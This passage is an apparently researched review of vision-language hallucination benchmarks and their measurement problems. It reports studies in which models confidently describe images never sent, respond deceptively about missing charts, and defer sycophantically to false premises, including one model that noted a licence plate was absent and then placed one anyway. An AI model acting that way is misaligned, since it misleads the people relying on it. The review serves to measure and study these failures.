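### Repeatability and validity

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, borrowed four checks from psychological testing and applied them to hallucination benchmarks, using 20 versions of nine open models:

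- They ran each benchmark twice with different random seeds and correlated the two sets of scores.
- They reworded the questions and correlated the new scores with the old ones.
- They inspected a sample of items for wrong or unclear answers.
- They correlated the automatic scores with people's judgements of the same responses.

A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores line up perfectly. MMHal, the last test in the table, has open-ended questions, and another model scores the answers.

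| Benchmark | Repeated run | Reworded questions | Valid items | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.9996 | 0.36 | 84% | 0.96 |
| AMBER, yes/no questions | 0.9986 | 0.36 | 90% | 0.93 |
| AMBER, captions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 74% | 0.88 |
| MMHal | 0.88 | 0.88 | 79% | 0.75 |

POPE gives nearly identical results when repeated, but its scores poorly predict scores on reworded questions. The rewording reversed the correct answer, as in "Is there no knife in the image?", so a model that understood both versions would have reversed its answers too. Qwen-VL's share of "yes" answers fell from 33% to 2%, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 50%. Yan, Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops to a habit of answering "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. Difficulty with negation could also explain them, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

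A model's tendency to favor "yes" raises its false-positive rate on POPE, while a tendency to favor "no" lowers it. Caption length can similarly bias hallucination scores. When the prompt changed from "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image.", the average response from one version of InstructBLIP fell from 105 words to 10, and its hallucination rate (CHAIR) on AMBER fell from 15.1% to 3.7%.

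The share of POPE items that failed inspection, 16%, is consistent with *RePOPE*, which found that about 15% of the labels were wrong or ambiguous. POPE's high correlation with human judgement supports its ranking of models but not the accuracy of their scores, because a benchmark that missed half of every model's hallucinations would still correlate perfectly.

Yes/no tests miss some hallucinations because models often add an explanation after the "yes" or "no", and the explanation can contain a hallucination even when the answer is right. Yan, Zhang and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, HQH, that counts both wrong answers and false claims in the explanations. Of the responses from GLM-4V-9B, an open model, 32% had a wrong main answer, and 42% had a wrong answer or a false claim in the explanation. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figures were 33% and 37%. GPT-4o also scored the responses,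 so scoring errors may affect these figures.

Human labels are also least certain for the outputs that best represent what models normally write. Mickus and colleagues found that annotators agreed less about randomly sampled model outputs than about outputs that a model had preselected as likely to be informative or errors that people had invented on purpose.

### The no-image baseline

The no-image baseline is a model's score when researchers remove the image or replace it with a blank one. If every banana in a test is yellow, a model can answer "What colour is the banana?" correctly without using the image, and its error appears only when someone sends a photograph of a black banana. A high baseline therefore means that a model can score well by guessing, and that the test understates how often the model will hallucinate about unusual images.

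Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, measured this baseline for four leading models on six image and video benchmarks. They sent the usual questions without the images and without saying they were missing. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on three of the benchmarks, calculated partly from the numbers of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Without images | With images |
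|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% |

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy without any images. That ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, random guessing would achieve a third of GPT-5.1's normal accuracy. But even without images, GPT-5.1 scored about twice as well as random guessing on all three tests, so it must be possible to infer many answers from the text of the questions.

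The no-image baseline also depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. Benchmark designers often use this kind of prompt to find and remove questions that don't need an image, so they may miss many of them.

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter called B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed about three quarters of each benchmark and changed the ranking of the models on two of the three. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%. These figures are hard to interpret because the filter also removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 58% of four-option questions, so B-Clean would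 discard more than half of even a perfect test. A score of 15.4% is also below the 20% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the filter leaves behind questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

These benchmarks measure accuracy on difficult questions rather than hallucination specifically. POPE's questions are harder to answer from the text alone because half of them ask about objects that are absent from the image, and the adversarial ones ask about plausible objects.

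### Familiar images and leaked questions

A model may also score well because its training data included the test images. POPE's photographs come from COCO's public validation set, and developers collect training data from the public web. If a model was trained on these photographs and their captions, it will probably hallucinate less on them than on a user's own pictures.

Direct evidence for leakage is limited. Asadi and colleagues found that, without images, Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly when the prompt named the benchmark. They take this as a sign that the model had learned patterns from the benchmark's published data, possibly including test questions. The result does not show that the model had memorised particular answers.

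In another experiment, they showed that a model can exploit such patterns without having seen the test questions. They trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On unpublished test questions, it beat the leading vision-language models and scored more than 10% above the average radiologist. The underlying language model was about nine months older than the benchmark, so it was unlikely to have seen the questions before. The comparison is uneven, since neither the radiologists nor the other models had practised on 100,000 similar questions, but the result still shows that a model can score high on ReXVQA without looking at an X-ray.

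No study described here measures how much leakage lowers a model's score on POPE or CHAIR. The closest evidence is that the older captioning model TopDown hallucinated more often when the test photographs paired objects in new ways.

### Blanking, masking and adding noise

*Seeing without Looking* tested how much of an image models need to pass a benchmark. The researchers ran seven open models, including LLaVA-1.5 and models from four newer families, on 300 POPE questions and three other benchmarks. They painted part of each image black or blended it with random noise. The table shows the range of POPE accuracy across the models.

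| Image | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 94–98% |
| Half black | 85–89% |
| Three quarters black | 76–81% |
| Half noise | 78–93% |
| Three quarters noise | 54–75% |
| Entirely black | 50–57% |

*Seeing without Looking* found that accuracy on POPE held up well even when most of the image was missing. It concludes that POPE is a weak test of whether a model uses fine visual detail, since a rough impression of the scene is often enough to answer the questions.

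The entirely black image served as the no-image baseline because some models require an image. This baseline is weak for POPE because most models answered "no" to every question about whether an object was present, which is correct for a black image. The resulting 50% could mean that the models read the black image correctly, not that they were unable to guess the answers without the original image. On A-OKVQA, which has four answer options, the models still scored 38–51% with black images, well above the 25% expected from random guessing.

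Most of the lost accuracy came from missed objects rather than hallucinated ones. In a version of POPE that allowed "unknown" as an answer, covering three quarters of the image raised the share of missed objects by 14 to 37 points, depending on the model, while the false-positive rate changed by −2 to +7 points. Noise had a much larger effect on one model, Gemma 3. With half noise, it chose "unknown" for 36% of the questions, and its false-positive rate on the rest rose from 12% to 51%.

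The "unknown" option made little difference to most models. With three quarters noise, Gemma 3 and the largest Qwen3 model chose it about 80% of the time, but none of the other five chose it more than 16% of the time.

More targeted edits did produce hallucinations. The researchers took POPE questions about objects that were present and blacked out each object along its exact outline. The models still answered "yes" 67–94% of the time. These answers are not clearly wrong, because a glove-shaped hole in a picture of a baseball player is good evidence of a glove. When the researchers instead blacked out a whole rectangle around the object, which hides its shape, the models answered "yes" 44–84% of the time.

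The clearest result comes from 117 images in which an image editor replaced the object asked about with an unrelated one. The correct answer was "no", but six models still answered "yes" in 27–63% of cases. The same models wrongly answered "yes" to only 1–12% of the ordinary POPE questions about absent objects. A standard POPE score therefore understates how often these models hallucinate an object when the rest of the scene suggests it. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample is small.

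The results for written descriptions were less consistent. On AMBER, Qwen3-8B hallucinated an object in 33% of its responses with the original images, 27% when the images were three quarters noise, and 46% when they were half black. When the images were entirely black, Qwen3-8B hallucinated objects in 96% of its descriptions and InternVL3 in none. *Seeing without Looking* acknowledges that some of this spread may come from the automatic scoring.

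### Answers about images that were never sent

If a user forgets to attach a photograph or an upload fails, the correct response is to say that no image has arrived. Any description of the image is a hallucination. Standard benchmarks always include an image, so they do not test for this error.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an early company test of this situation. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often its models responded deceptively about the missing charts. The rate was 87% for the earlier model o3 and 9% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. In its launch announcement, OpenAI described these responses as confident answers about images that did not exist.

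The improvement came after OpenAI trained the model on this problem by removing important content, such as images, from some training requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete them. The 9% figure may therefore not apply to requests unlike the training examples.

Asadi and colleagues found much higher rates in 2026. They wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images in 20 categories, from X-rays to handwritten notes, and sent them to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342". When asked for the tissue type on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

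The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Asadi and colleagues counted every response that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty, while OpenAI counted responses it classed as deceptive. The questions and model settings also differed. Prompt wording also had a large effect. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described absent images 90–100% of the time.

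The models detected missing images more often in consumer chat apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use. That advantage largely disappeared when the prompt stated that it had one attachment. An automated system could create this situation by losing an image but still reporting an attachment.

A model that invents an image when none is present may still use the image when there is one, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image. If the answers match, the model may have ignored the image, or it may have read the image correctly and reached the answer it would have guessed anyway. *Mirage Probes* therefore treats a match only as indirect evidence that the model ignored the image, and looks for further signs in the model's internal states.

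Companies have since broadened their tests. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the model's system card. OpenAI checked GPT-5.4 Thinking for deceptive behaviour on prompts chosen to represent real conversations. Results on representative prompts are closer to the rate in deployment because they reflect how often a problem occurs. If one request in 1,000 lacked its image, even o3's rate of 87% would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall hallucination rate.

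## Hallucination tests that alter the input of the same item

If a model hallucinates more on a set of blurred photographs than on POPE, the cause may be the blur, the choice of photographs, the wording of the questions or the quality of the labels. A paired test removes most of this uncertainty by comparing the model's answers to the same item with and without the blur.

### How pairing isolates a change

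The clean and altered versions of an item share a scene, a question and a correct answer, so a hard question is hard in both, and a wrong label usually distorts both scores. If the model answers consistently when asked the same question again, any difference between the scores must come from the alteration.

Pairing also reveals changes that an average hides. Suppose a model answers 85 of 100 clean questions correctly. After an alteration, it gets 15 of those 85 wrong but happens to get 10 of the other 15 right. Accuracy falls by only five points, to 80%, although 25 answers changed between right and wrong. Yan and colleagues therefore report a resistance rate for SHALE, the benchmark of computer-generated images whose error rates appeared in the arithmetic above:

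Resistance rate = items correct in both versions ÷ items correct in the clean version

In this example it is 70/85, or 82%.

The comparison is clean only if the alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged. Cropping the knife out of a kitchen photograph changes the answer to "Is there a knife?" from "yes" to "no". If blur makes a receipt illegible, the right response is to abstain. In both cases, researchers need a new correct answer for the altered image, and the two versions no longer pose quite the same problem.

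### Hallu-PI

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe their benchmark, *Hallu-PI*, as the first to test hallucination on altered inputs. It has 1,260 altered images, based on free stock photographs of 11 types of object. Its seven alterations are noise, blur, fog, pixelation, cropping, joining four pictures into a grid, and misleading prompts. The team tested 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision.

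For yes/no questions, Hallu-PI uses a score called ACC+. Each item has one question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no", such as "Is there a cup in the image?" and "Is there no cup in the image?" The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Random guessing scores 25%, and always answering "yes" scores 0%. ACC+ can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. On clean images, LLaVA answered 51.5% of the questions correctly, but its ACC+ was 6.3%. ACC+ measures more than hallucination, since a model can also fail an item by missing an object or misunderstanding the word "no".

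The overall score is the average of ACC+ and the share of written descriptions without a hallucination. Higher is better for every figure in the table.

| Model | ACC+, clean | ACC+, noise | ACC+, four-picture grid | Overall, clean | Overall, four-picture grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro Vision | 46.0 | 44.2 | 33.7 | 44.6 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4V | 47.3 | 42.3 | 34.3 | 42.0 | 18.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 43.0 | 42.6 | 8.0 | 32.4 | 5.9 |

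Noise lowered average ACC+ only slightly, from 31.9 to 29.7, across the nine models with published noise results. This small drop is uncertain, because Ding and colleagues report two different ACC+ scores for GPT-4V in fog, 47.8 and 40.1.

The grid more than halved the overall scores of all three models in the table. Most of GPT-4V's loss came from its descriptions, where the share containing a hallucination rose from 63.3% to 98.3%. But the grid changes several things at once. The clean prompt asks about "the image", while the grid prompt asks about one position, such as the top-left picture. Each picture also gets fewer pixels if the model shrinks the grid to its usual input size. And describing an object from another picture in the grid probably counts as a hallucination, even though the object is visible.

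Adding a reminder to the prompt to focus on the image content cut GPT-4V's error rate on grids from 98.3% to 40.0%. The pictures were the same, so the model could already see enough to avoid many of these errors. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate test for multi-image input.

In the cropping test, annotators cropped images of common English words, and the models had to count the letters that remained. A model that recognises the word may count the letters it expects instead of those it can see. GPT-4V's hallucination rate rose from 33.3% to 73.3%, and Gemini's from 26.7% to 56.7%. The published percentages imply that this test used only about 30 images, so one image changes a model's rate by more than three percentage points. Because the test covers only letter counting, it provides little evidence about how models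 handle other cropped images, such as a badly framed photograph of a kitchen.

The changes in score between Hallu-PI's clean and altered versions are more informative than its absolute rates, because both versions use the same scoring method. The absolute rates do not estimate how often the models hallucinate in use. GPT-4V's CHAIR score was 66.1% on Hallu-PI's clean images, compared with 4.6% on AMBER. Such a large gap probably reflects differences in how the two teams listed and matched objects.

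### When a model says less

As on clean benchmarks, a hallucination score can improve because the model names fewer objects. Suppose each object a model names has a 10% chance of being invented. A description that names ten objects then has a 65% chance of containing at least one invention, compared with 27% for a description that names three. If noise makes the model's descriptions shorter, the share of descriptions with a hallucination falls, even though each named object is as likely to be invented as before.

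Hallu-PI's figures for the four-picture grids show how far coverage and the two hallucination measures can diverge.

| Model | Coverage | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated (CHAIR) | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 22.5% → 2.0% | 73.5% → 97.5% | 96.7% → 86.3% |
| InternLM-XComposer | 16.3% → 9.5% | 58.4% → 79.2% | 71.7% → 62.5% |
| GPT-4V | 66.6% → 53.6% | 66.1% → 63.6% | 63.3% → 98.3% |

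MultiModal-GPT produced fewer descriptions with a hallucination, but it now named almost none of the objects in the image, and nearly everything it did name was wrong. GPT-4V's CHAIR score improved, but almost every description now contained an error.

Noise may have had a similar effect on GPT-4V. The share of its descriptions that contained a hallucination fell from 63.3% to 54.2% on noisy images, while CHAIR rose slightly, from 66.1% to 66.9%. Shorter descriptions would produce this pattern, but Ding and colleagues do not report coverage for noisy images, so other explanations remain possible.

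*Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) tested a modified LLaVA-1.5 on damaged images. Damage generally lowered coverage, and Gaussian noise also increased hallucination on AMBER, so lower coverage does not guarantee fewer hallucinations.

### SHALE

SHALE has more than 30,000 image-instruction pairs. Yan and colleagues filled in templates to make descriptions such as "A toy bear in brown in front of a television", then generated images from them with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The description also supplies the correct answer, in this case that the bear is brown. Automatic checks flagged images that matched their descriptions poorly for human review. In a final sample of 500 images, fewer than 5% had flaws, mostly small distortions. Using new images also avoids testing models on photographs that may have been in their training data.

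The benchmark has ten alterations. Four change the image: a new artistic style, ordinary corruption, adversarial noise (noise optimised to disrupt an image encoder) and distracting text placed in the scene. Two change the question. One makes the wrong options more similar to the right one, and the other adds a misleading sentence before the question. The remaining four each combine the misleading sentence with one of the image alterations. The style test is not strictly paired, because the generator draws a new picture in the new style.

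The table shows the average accuracy of 21 models, and the accuracy of three individual models, on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would score 38.1%.

| Input | Average | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-13B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.9% | 78.8% | 69.8% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary corruption | 84.5% | 78.7% | 69.0% | 94.0% |
| Adversarial noise | 81.6% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 92.5% |
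| Distracting text in the image | 60.0% | 58.5% | 66.7% | 79.1% |
| Misleading sentence | 51.0% | 36.9% | 64.1% | 83.8% |
| Distracting text and misleading sentence | 36.9% | 25.3% | 61.5% | 70.8% |
| No image | 40.0% | 37.1% | 41.7% | 30.8% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B scored lower with either kind of misleading text than it did without any image. A score of 25% suggests that the model often adopted the false answer in the text, since ignoring the image alone should have left its score near 37%. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost nearly 23 points but still answered most questions correctly.

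A high score on clean images does not guarantee that a model will resist misleading text. InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B dropped from 92.2% on clean images to 20.2% when both kinds of text were present. InstructBLIP-13B was among the weakest models on clean images, but it lost only eight points and scored much higher than InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B when the text was misleading.

Image damage also lowered scores more when the prompt was misleading. Adversarial noise lowered scores by 3.3 points with a neutral question and by 6.5 points when a misleading sentence came first. Ordinary corruption lowered them by 0.4 and 1.4 points, respectively. This fits the earlier account of the language prior, in which weaker image evidence matters most when the text favours a wrong answer.

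The models also answered free-form questions and wrote captions, and a judge model checked each response for hallucination. On clean images, 71% of the free-form answers and 68% of the captions passed. For altered images, Yan and colleagues report only the average of the two tasks.

| Image | Written responses without a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Clean | 69.6% |
| Ordinary corruption | 67.6% |
| Adversarial noise | 57.8% |
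| Distracting text | 53.0% |

Ordinary corruption lowered scores on written answers by two points, compared with 0.4 on questions with fixed options. Adversarial noise lowered them by nearly 12 points, compared with three. Tests with fixed options may therefore understate how much image damage affects written answers. However, SHALE does not report coverage, so models that write less may have an advantage in these figures.

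### How severe the corruptions were

The small effects of ordinary corruption depend on how strong the corruption was. Ding and colleagues applied noise, blur, fog and pixelation at a strength drawn at random from five levels. They report one average for each type and note that some images hardly changed. Each average could therefore combine almost no effect at the mild levels with a substantial effect at the strongest.

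For SHALE, Yan and colleagues randomly applied operations such as salt-and-pepper noise, Gaussian blur and JPEG compression, but they do not state how strong these were or give separate scores for each type. Neither benchmark supports the conclusion that vision-language models are robust to noise or blur in general.

Stronger corruption and more demanding images can reverse the pattern. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) applied 20 kinds of corruption, most of them at five strengths, to images from existing benchmarks. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, fell from 74.9% to 63.9% on six benchmarks that include charts, infographics and text in photographs. In a separate test, adding irrelevant details to images lowered the same model's accuracy by only 1.2 points. Part of the 11-point loss occurs because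 the corruptions include removing the image completely. Corruption also destroys small print more easily than the colour of a large object.

### Irrelevant and misleading additions

Sun and colleagues used an image editor to add true but irrelevant details, such as an extra fact beside a chart, to 506 images. People checked that the correct answers had not changed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1%, and GPT-4o's from 76.7% to 69.2%. The added detail appeared in 53% of GPT-5's wrong answers but only 9% of its correct ones. This suggests that the detail contributed to the errors, although answers to hard questions may also include more details.

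*Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026) compares distractions in text and images. Its benchmark, I-ScienceQA, adds irrelevant or misleading material to school science questions. In one example, the sentence "The Earth is actually flat" comes before a question about whether an object is shiny or scratchy.

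Added text usually lowered scores more than an added image did. The small open model InternVL2-2B lost 9.1 points with text and 4.6 with an unrelated image, while GPT-4o lost 2.0 and 0.5. But when Liu, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on RealWorldQA, another question set, the image lowered some models' scores more. Qwen2-VL, for example, fell from 67.2% to 62.1% with added text and to 57.0% with an added image.

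These losses are much smaller than the 34 points that the average model lost in SHALE when the prompt included a misleading sentence. One likely reason is that SHALE's sentence supports a particular wrong answer. If the picture shows a raccoon and "squirrel" is an option, the prompt might begin with a statement that there seems to be a squirrel in the forest. A false claim about the shape of the Earth does not favour "shiny" or "scratchy" as an answer. Results for VL-Rethinker, a model trained to reason before answering, fit this explanation. Contradictory and misleading hints each lowered its accuracy by about three points, irrelevant ones by 1.3 points, and non sequiturs not at all.

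Both studies measure accuracy, so some of these errors may be miscalculations rather than hallucinations.

### Misleading prompts and deference to the user

Misleading prompts in Hallu-PI affected some models much more than others. One prompt stated that a picture of apples and bananas contained two other kinds of fruit and asked for their names. With such prompts, 90.0% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained a hallucination, up from 63.3% with neutral ones. GPT-4V's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.3%. On the yes/no questions, Gemini's ACC+ fell from 96.7% to 13.3%, with GPT-4V's dropping only to 90.0%. This test also appears to have used about 30 images.

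Such prompts are arguably ordinary noise, because people misremember what is in their photographs and mistake one object for another. If a model then describes fruit that is not there, the hallucination counts towards the deployment rate whatever caused it.

The case for a separate category is that the image may be clear and the model may have read it correctly, so a better camera would not prevent the error. Sycophancy is researchers' term for the tendency to go along with a user's stated or implied opinion, even against the evidence; *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) defines it similarly. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) describes earlier work in which models abandoned correct answers about images when users disagreed.

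A paired test that keeps the same photograph and changes only the question can help separate the two problems. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way with 258 COCO photographs. For each photograph, it paired a visible object, such as a newspaper, with an absent one that looks similar, such as a magazine. The models then answered four questions.

| Question | Average accuracy |
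|---|---|
| Is the visible object in the image? | 97.4% |
| Is the absent lookalike in the image? | 77.8% |
| Where is an unrelated absent object? | 72.8% |
| Where is the absent lookalike? | 43.5% |

To answer the last two questions correctly, a model must reject the premise or at least not accept it. The drop to 43.5% shows that visual similarity and a false premise lower scores much more together than separately. A second judge model gave a similar average, 42.4%, so the result does not depend on one judge.

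Reasoning before answering lowered average accuracy on the hardest question from 60.9% to 40.2% across the five models that had a reasoning mode. In more than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on that question, the same model had correctly answered that the lookalike was absent when asked directly. In one error that poor vision cannot explain, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that the photograph had no licence plate and that it had to answer anyway, then placed the licence plate to the right of a street sign.

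Deference does not explain everything. Text inside a SHALE image is not the user's opinion, yet it lowered the average model's score by 25 points. Models may treat any nearby text as evidence. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found support for this view by placing captions before questions about images. Open models became less accurate with wrong captions and more accurate with correct ones. Adding "But I might be wrong" reduced both effects. Relying on text is often useful, because users usually describe their own photographs correctly, but it causes hallucinations when they do not.

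Giving models an option to abstain did not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues added "I'm not sure" to the answer choices, but when the captions were wrong, the five open reasoning models chose it only 0.3–10% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell slightly. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) found a related failure with blank images. In 28% of the cases examined across nine open models, the model's internal signals or output indicated that the image was missing, but the model still made up an answer.

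A benchmark should report results for misleading prompts separately from results for damaged images. One hallucination rate may be several times the other, and a combined average would hide that difference. Better image quality would reduce only the rate for damaged images.

### Synthetic images and older models

SHALE's images are generated from short templates and usually show one or two things. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these images may not capture the complexity of real scenes. Models' SHALE scores correlated strongly with their scores on other hallucination benchmarks. This supports using synthetic images to compare models, but it does not show that noise or misleading text would affect models' answers about photographs in the same way.

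The evidence that these results transfer to real-world conditions is strongest for misleading text. *PVFH-Bench* found that false premises had large effects in tests on COCO photographs. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites SCAM, a collection of real-world images containing misleading words, on which the accuracy of 99 models fell by an average of 26%. SHALE's drop of 25 points is similar, although the tasks and models differ. SHALE's result for ordinary corruption is less likely to transfer, because mild blur leaves a large, central object recognisable but can erase a small or distant one.

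Most of the models in these benchmarks are old. Those in Hallu-PI date from 2023 and early 2024, and the newest in SHALE include Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) and InternVL3 (2025). The benchmarks' exact hallucination rates should not be applied to models in use in late 2026.

Tests of newer models show progress on some of these problems. Hong and Quan found that earlier Qwen models invented answers about blank images, but Qwen3-VL almost never did. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, wrong captions affected OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro less than they affected open models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust. But misleading captions still caused errors in these models, and in one case a cooler was called a "bucket" to match the caption. Qwen3.5-Plus, the best model on *PVFH-Bench*, correctly identified 98.8% of the visible objects but failed to reject the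 false premise about a lookalike a quarter of the time, and 63% of the time with reasoning switched on.

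## Which image distortions cause errors

Unlike SHALE and Hallu-PI, *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) gives separate results for mild and strong distortion, and it tests 49 distortions one at a time. Most mild distortions do little harm, but a few change many answers, and these are not always the ones that look worst.

### Design of VLM-RobustBench

Forty-two of the distortions come in mild, medium and strong versions. The other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, are either on or off. That makes 133 settings (42 × 3 + 7), which include blur, noise, weather, compression, resizing, warping, colour changes and covered areas. The researchers applied every setting to 869 questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general image understanding, and to 532 from MMMU-Pro, the test of academic subjects that many models can partly pass without images.

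They tested 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Unless otherwise stated, the figures below are for nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. These models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. One percentage point on MMBench is about nine questions, so a one-point difference between two distortions means little.

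### Visual gain and relative corruption error

A loss of ten points is more serious if the image was worth only 12 points to begin with. *VLM-RobustBench* therefore compares each loss with what the model gains from having the image at all:

Visual gain = accuracy with clean images − accuracy without images

Relative corruption error = (accuracy with clean images − accuracy with distorted images) ÷ visual gain

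Qwen3-VL-8B answers 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean images, and its visual gain is 48.2 points, so it would score 42.0% without images. The most harmful setting, strong enlargement, lowers its accuracy by 30.2 points, to 60.0%. This is a loss of about a third of its accuracy, but its relative corruption error, the share of the visual gain that is lost, is 30.2/48.2, or 63%.

The average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench and only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Strong zoom blur, which streaks the image outwards from its centre, lowered scores by about 12 points on MMBench and 9 on MMMU-Pro. It therefore removed 25% of the visual gain on MMBench but 78% on MMMU-Pro.

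The ratio becomes unreliable when the gain is very small. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, two distortions had a relative corruption error above 100%, meaning the model did worse with the distorted images than with none. Its average relative corruption error over all 133 settings was −6.8%, because distortion slightly raised its average score. A model that barely uses the images will score about the same when they are distorted, so MMBench is the more informative of the two tests here.

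A model can lose more points to image distortion when it reasons before answering. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% on MMMU-Pro when answering directly and lost at most 8.9 points to any distortion. The version trained to reason before answering scored 50.0% but lost up to 23.1 points. It may have relied more on details in the images, but confirming this would require knowing its visual gain.

### Visible severity and actual damage

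The table shows how much accuracy the models lost on MMBench. Each percentage is a share of all combinations of a model and a distortion at that strength.

| Strength | At most 1 point | 1–3 points | 3–10 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 13% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Medium | 48% | 34% | 16% | 2% |
| Strong | 25% | 30% | 35% | 10% |
| On/off distortions | 14% | 19% | 52% | 14% |

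Roughly 65 to 90% of the mild distortions lowered a model's score by no more than one point. More answers changed than these small drops suggest, because newly correct answers offset much of the loss. On average, mild distortions turned 1.8% of answers from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right. With strong distortions, the figures were 6.3% and 1.8%.

The main exception among the mild distortions is glass blur, which randomly shifts pixels a short distance and blurs the result, as if the scene were behind frosted glass. At its mildest setting, it lowered scores by 8 points on average. Strong darkening, which leaves a tenth of the original brightness, lowered them by 1.6 points. In a breakdown by model family, the Qwen3-VL models lost more to darkening, 4.0 points, but that is still less than the 7.0 they lost to mild glass blur.

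The next table shows the average loss on MMBench, first for the Qwen3-VL models and then for the InternVL3.5 models. Shot noise is the grain in photographs taken in poor light, and elastic distortion bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber.

| Distortion | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | 2.3 / 3.8 | 13.1 / 17.6 | 28.7 / 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 / 0.8 | 6.0 / 7.9 | 25.3 / 26.3 |
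| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 1.6 | 4.7 / 7.2 | 10.9 / 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 9.8 | 5.6 / 8.3 | 4.1 / 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 3.3 | 2.2 / 6.0 | 5.1 / 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 1.6 | 6.1 / 13.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.6 |

*VLM-RobustBench* concludes that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. This is clearly true across different kinds of distortion. Strong JPEG compression covers a picture in visible blocks but barely reduces performance, while mild glass blur reduces it more than most strong distortions do.

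Within one kind of distortion, severity predicts the loss fairly well. The rank correlation between severity and loss averaged 0.71 on MMBench (1 would mean that every increase in severity increased the loss). It was only 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, but the losses there were so small that a few questions could change how they ranked.

Glass blur does less harm at higher settings, which may have more to do with how the levels are defined than with the models. Only the width of the blur changes between levels. A wider blur may smooth over the displaced pixels, so the "mild" version contains more fine scrambling than the "strong" one. Ratings from human viewers would show whether the mild version looks better.

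An app that rejects dark or heavily compressed photographs would exclude many images that the models can read and still accept warped images that they cannot read.

The pattern also helps explain why ordinary corruption had so little effect in SHALE. Its random mix included JPEG compression, which is almost harmless even at high strength. A mix with more enlargement and warping would have had a larger average effect, so a single score for "corruption" depends mostly on which distortions the researchers chose.

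### Resizing and warping

Enlargement and elastic distortion lowered scores the most. At full strength, enlargement reduced individual models' scores by 26 to 34 points and elastic distortion by 23 to 29. Together with similar changes to an image's geometry or resolution, they accounted for about two thirds of the cases in which a model lost more than ten points on MMBench.

*VLM-RobustBench* suggests that the cause is how encoders divide an image into patches. The encoder of LLaVA-1.5, for instance, cuts its 336 × 336 input into a grid of 24 × 24 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and it learned what edges and textures look like inside patches of that size. Darkening changes the pixel values but leaves each edge where it was. Warping bends edges and moves them into neighbouring patches. Resizing changes how much of an object fits into one patch. It also replaces the original pixels with averages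 of their neighbours, which softens or distorts fine patterns.

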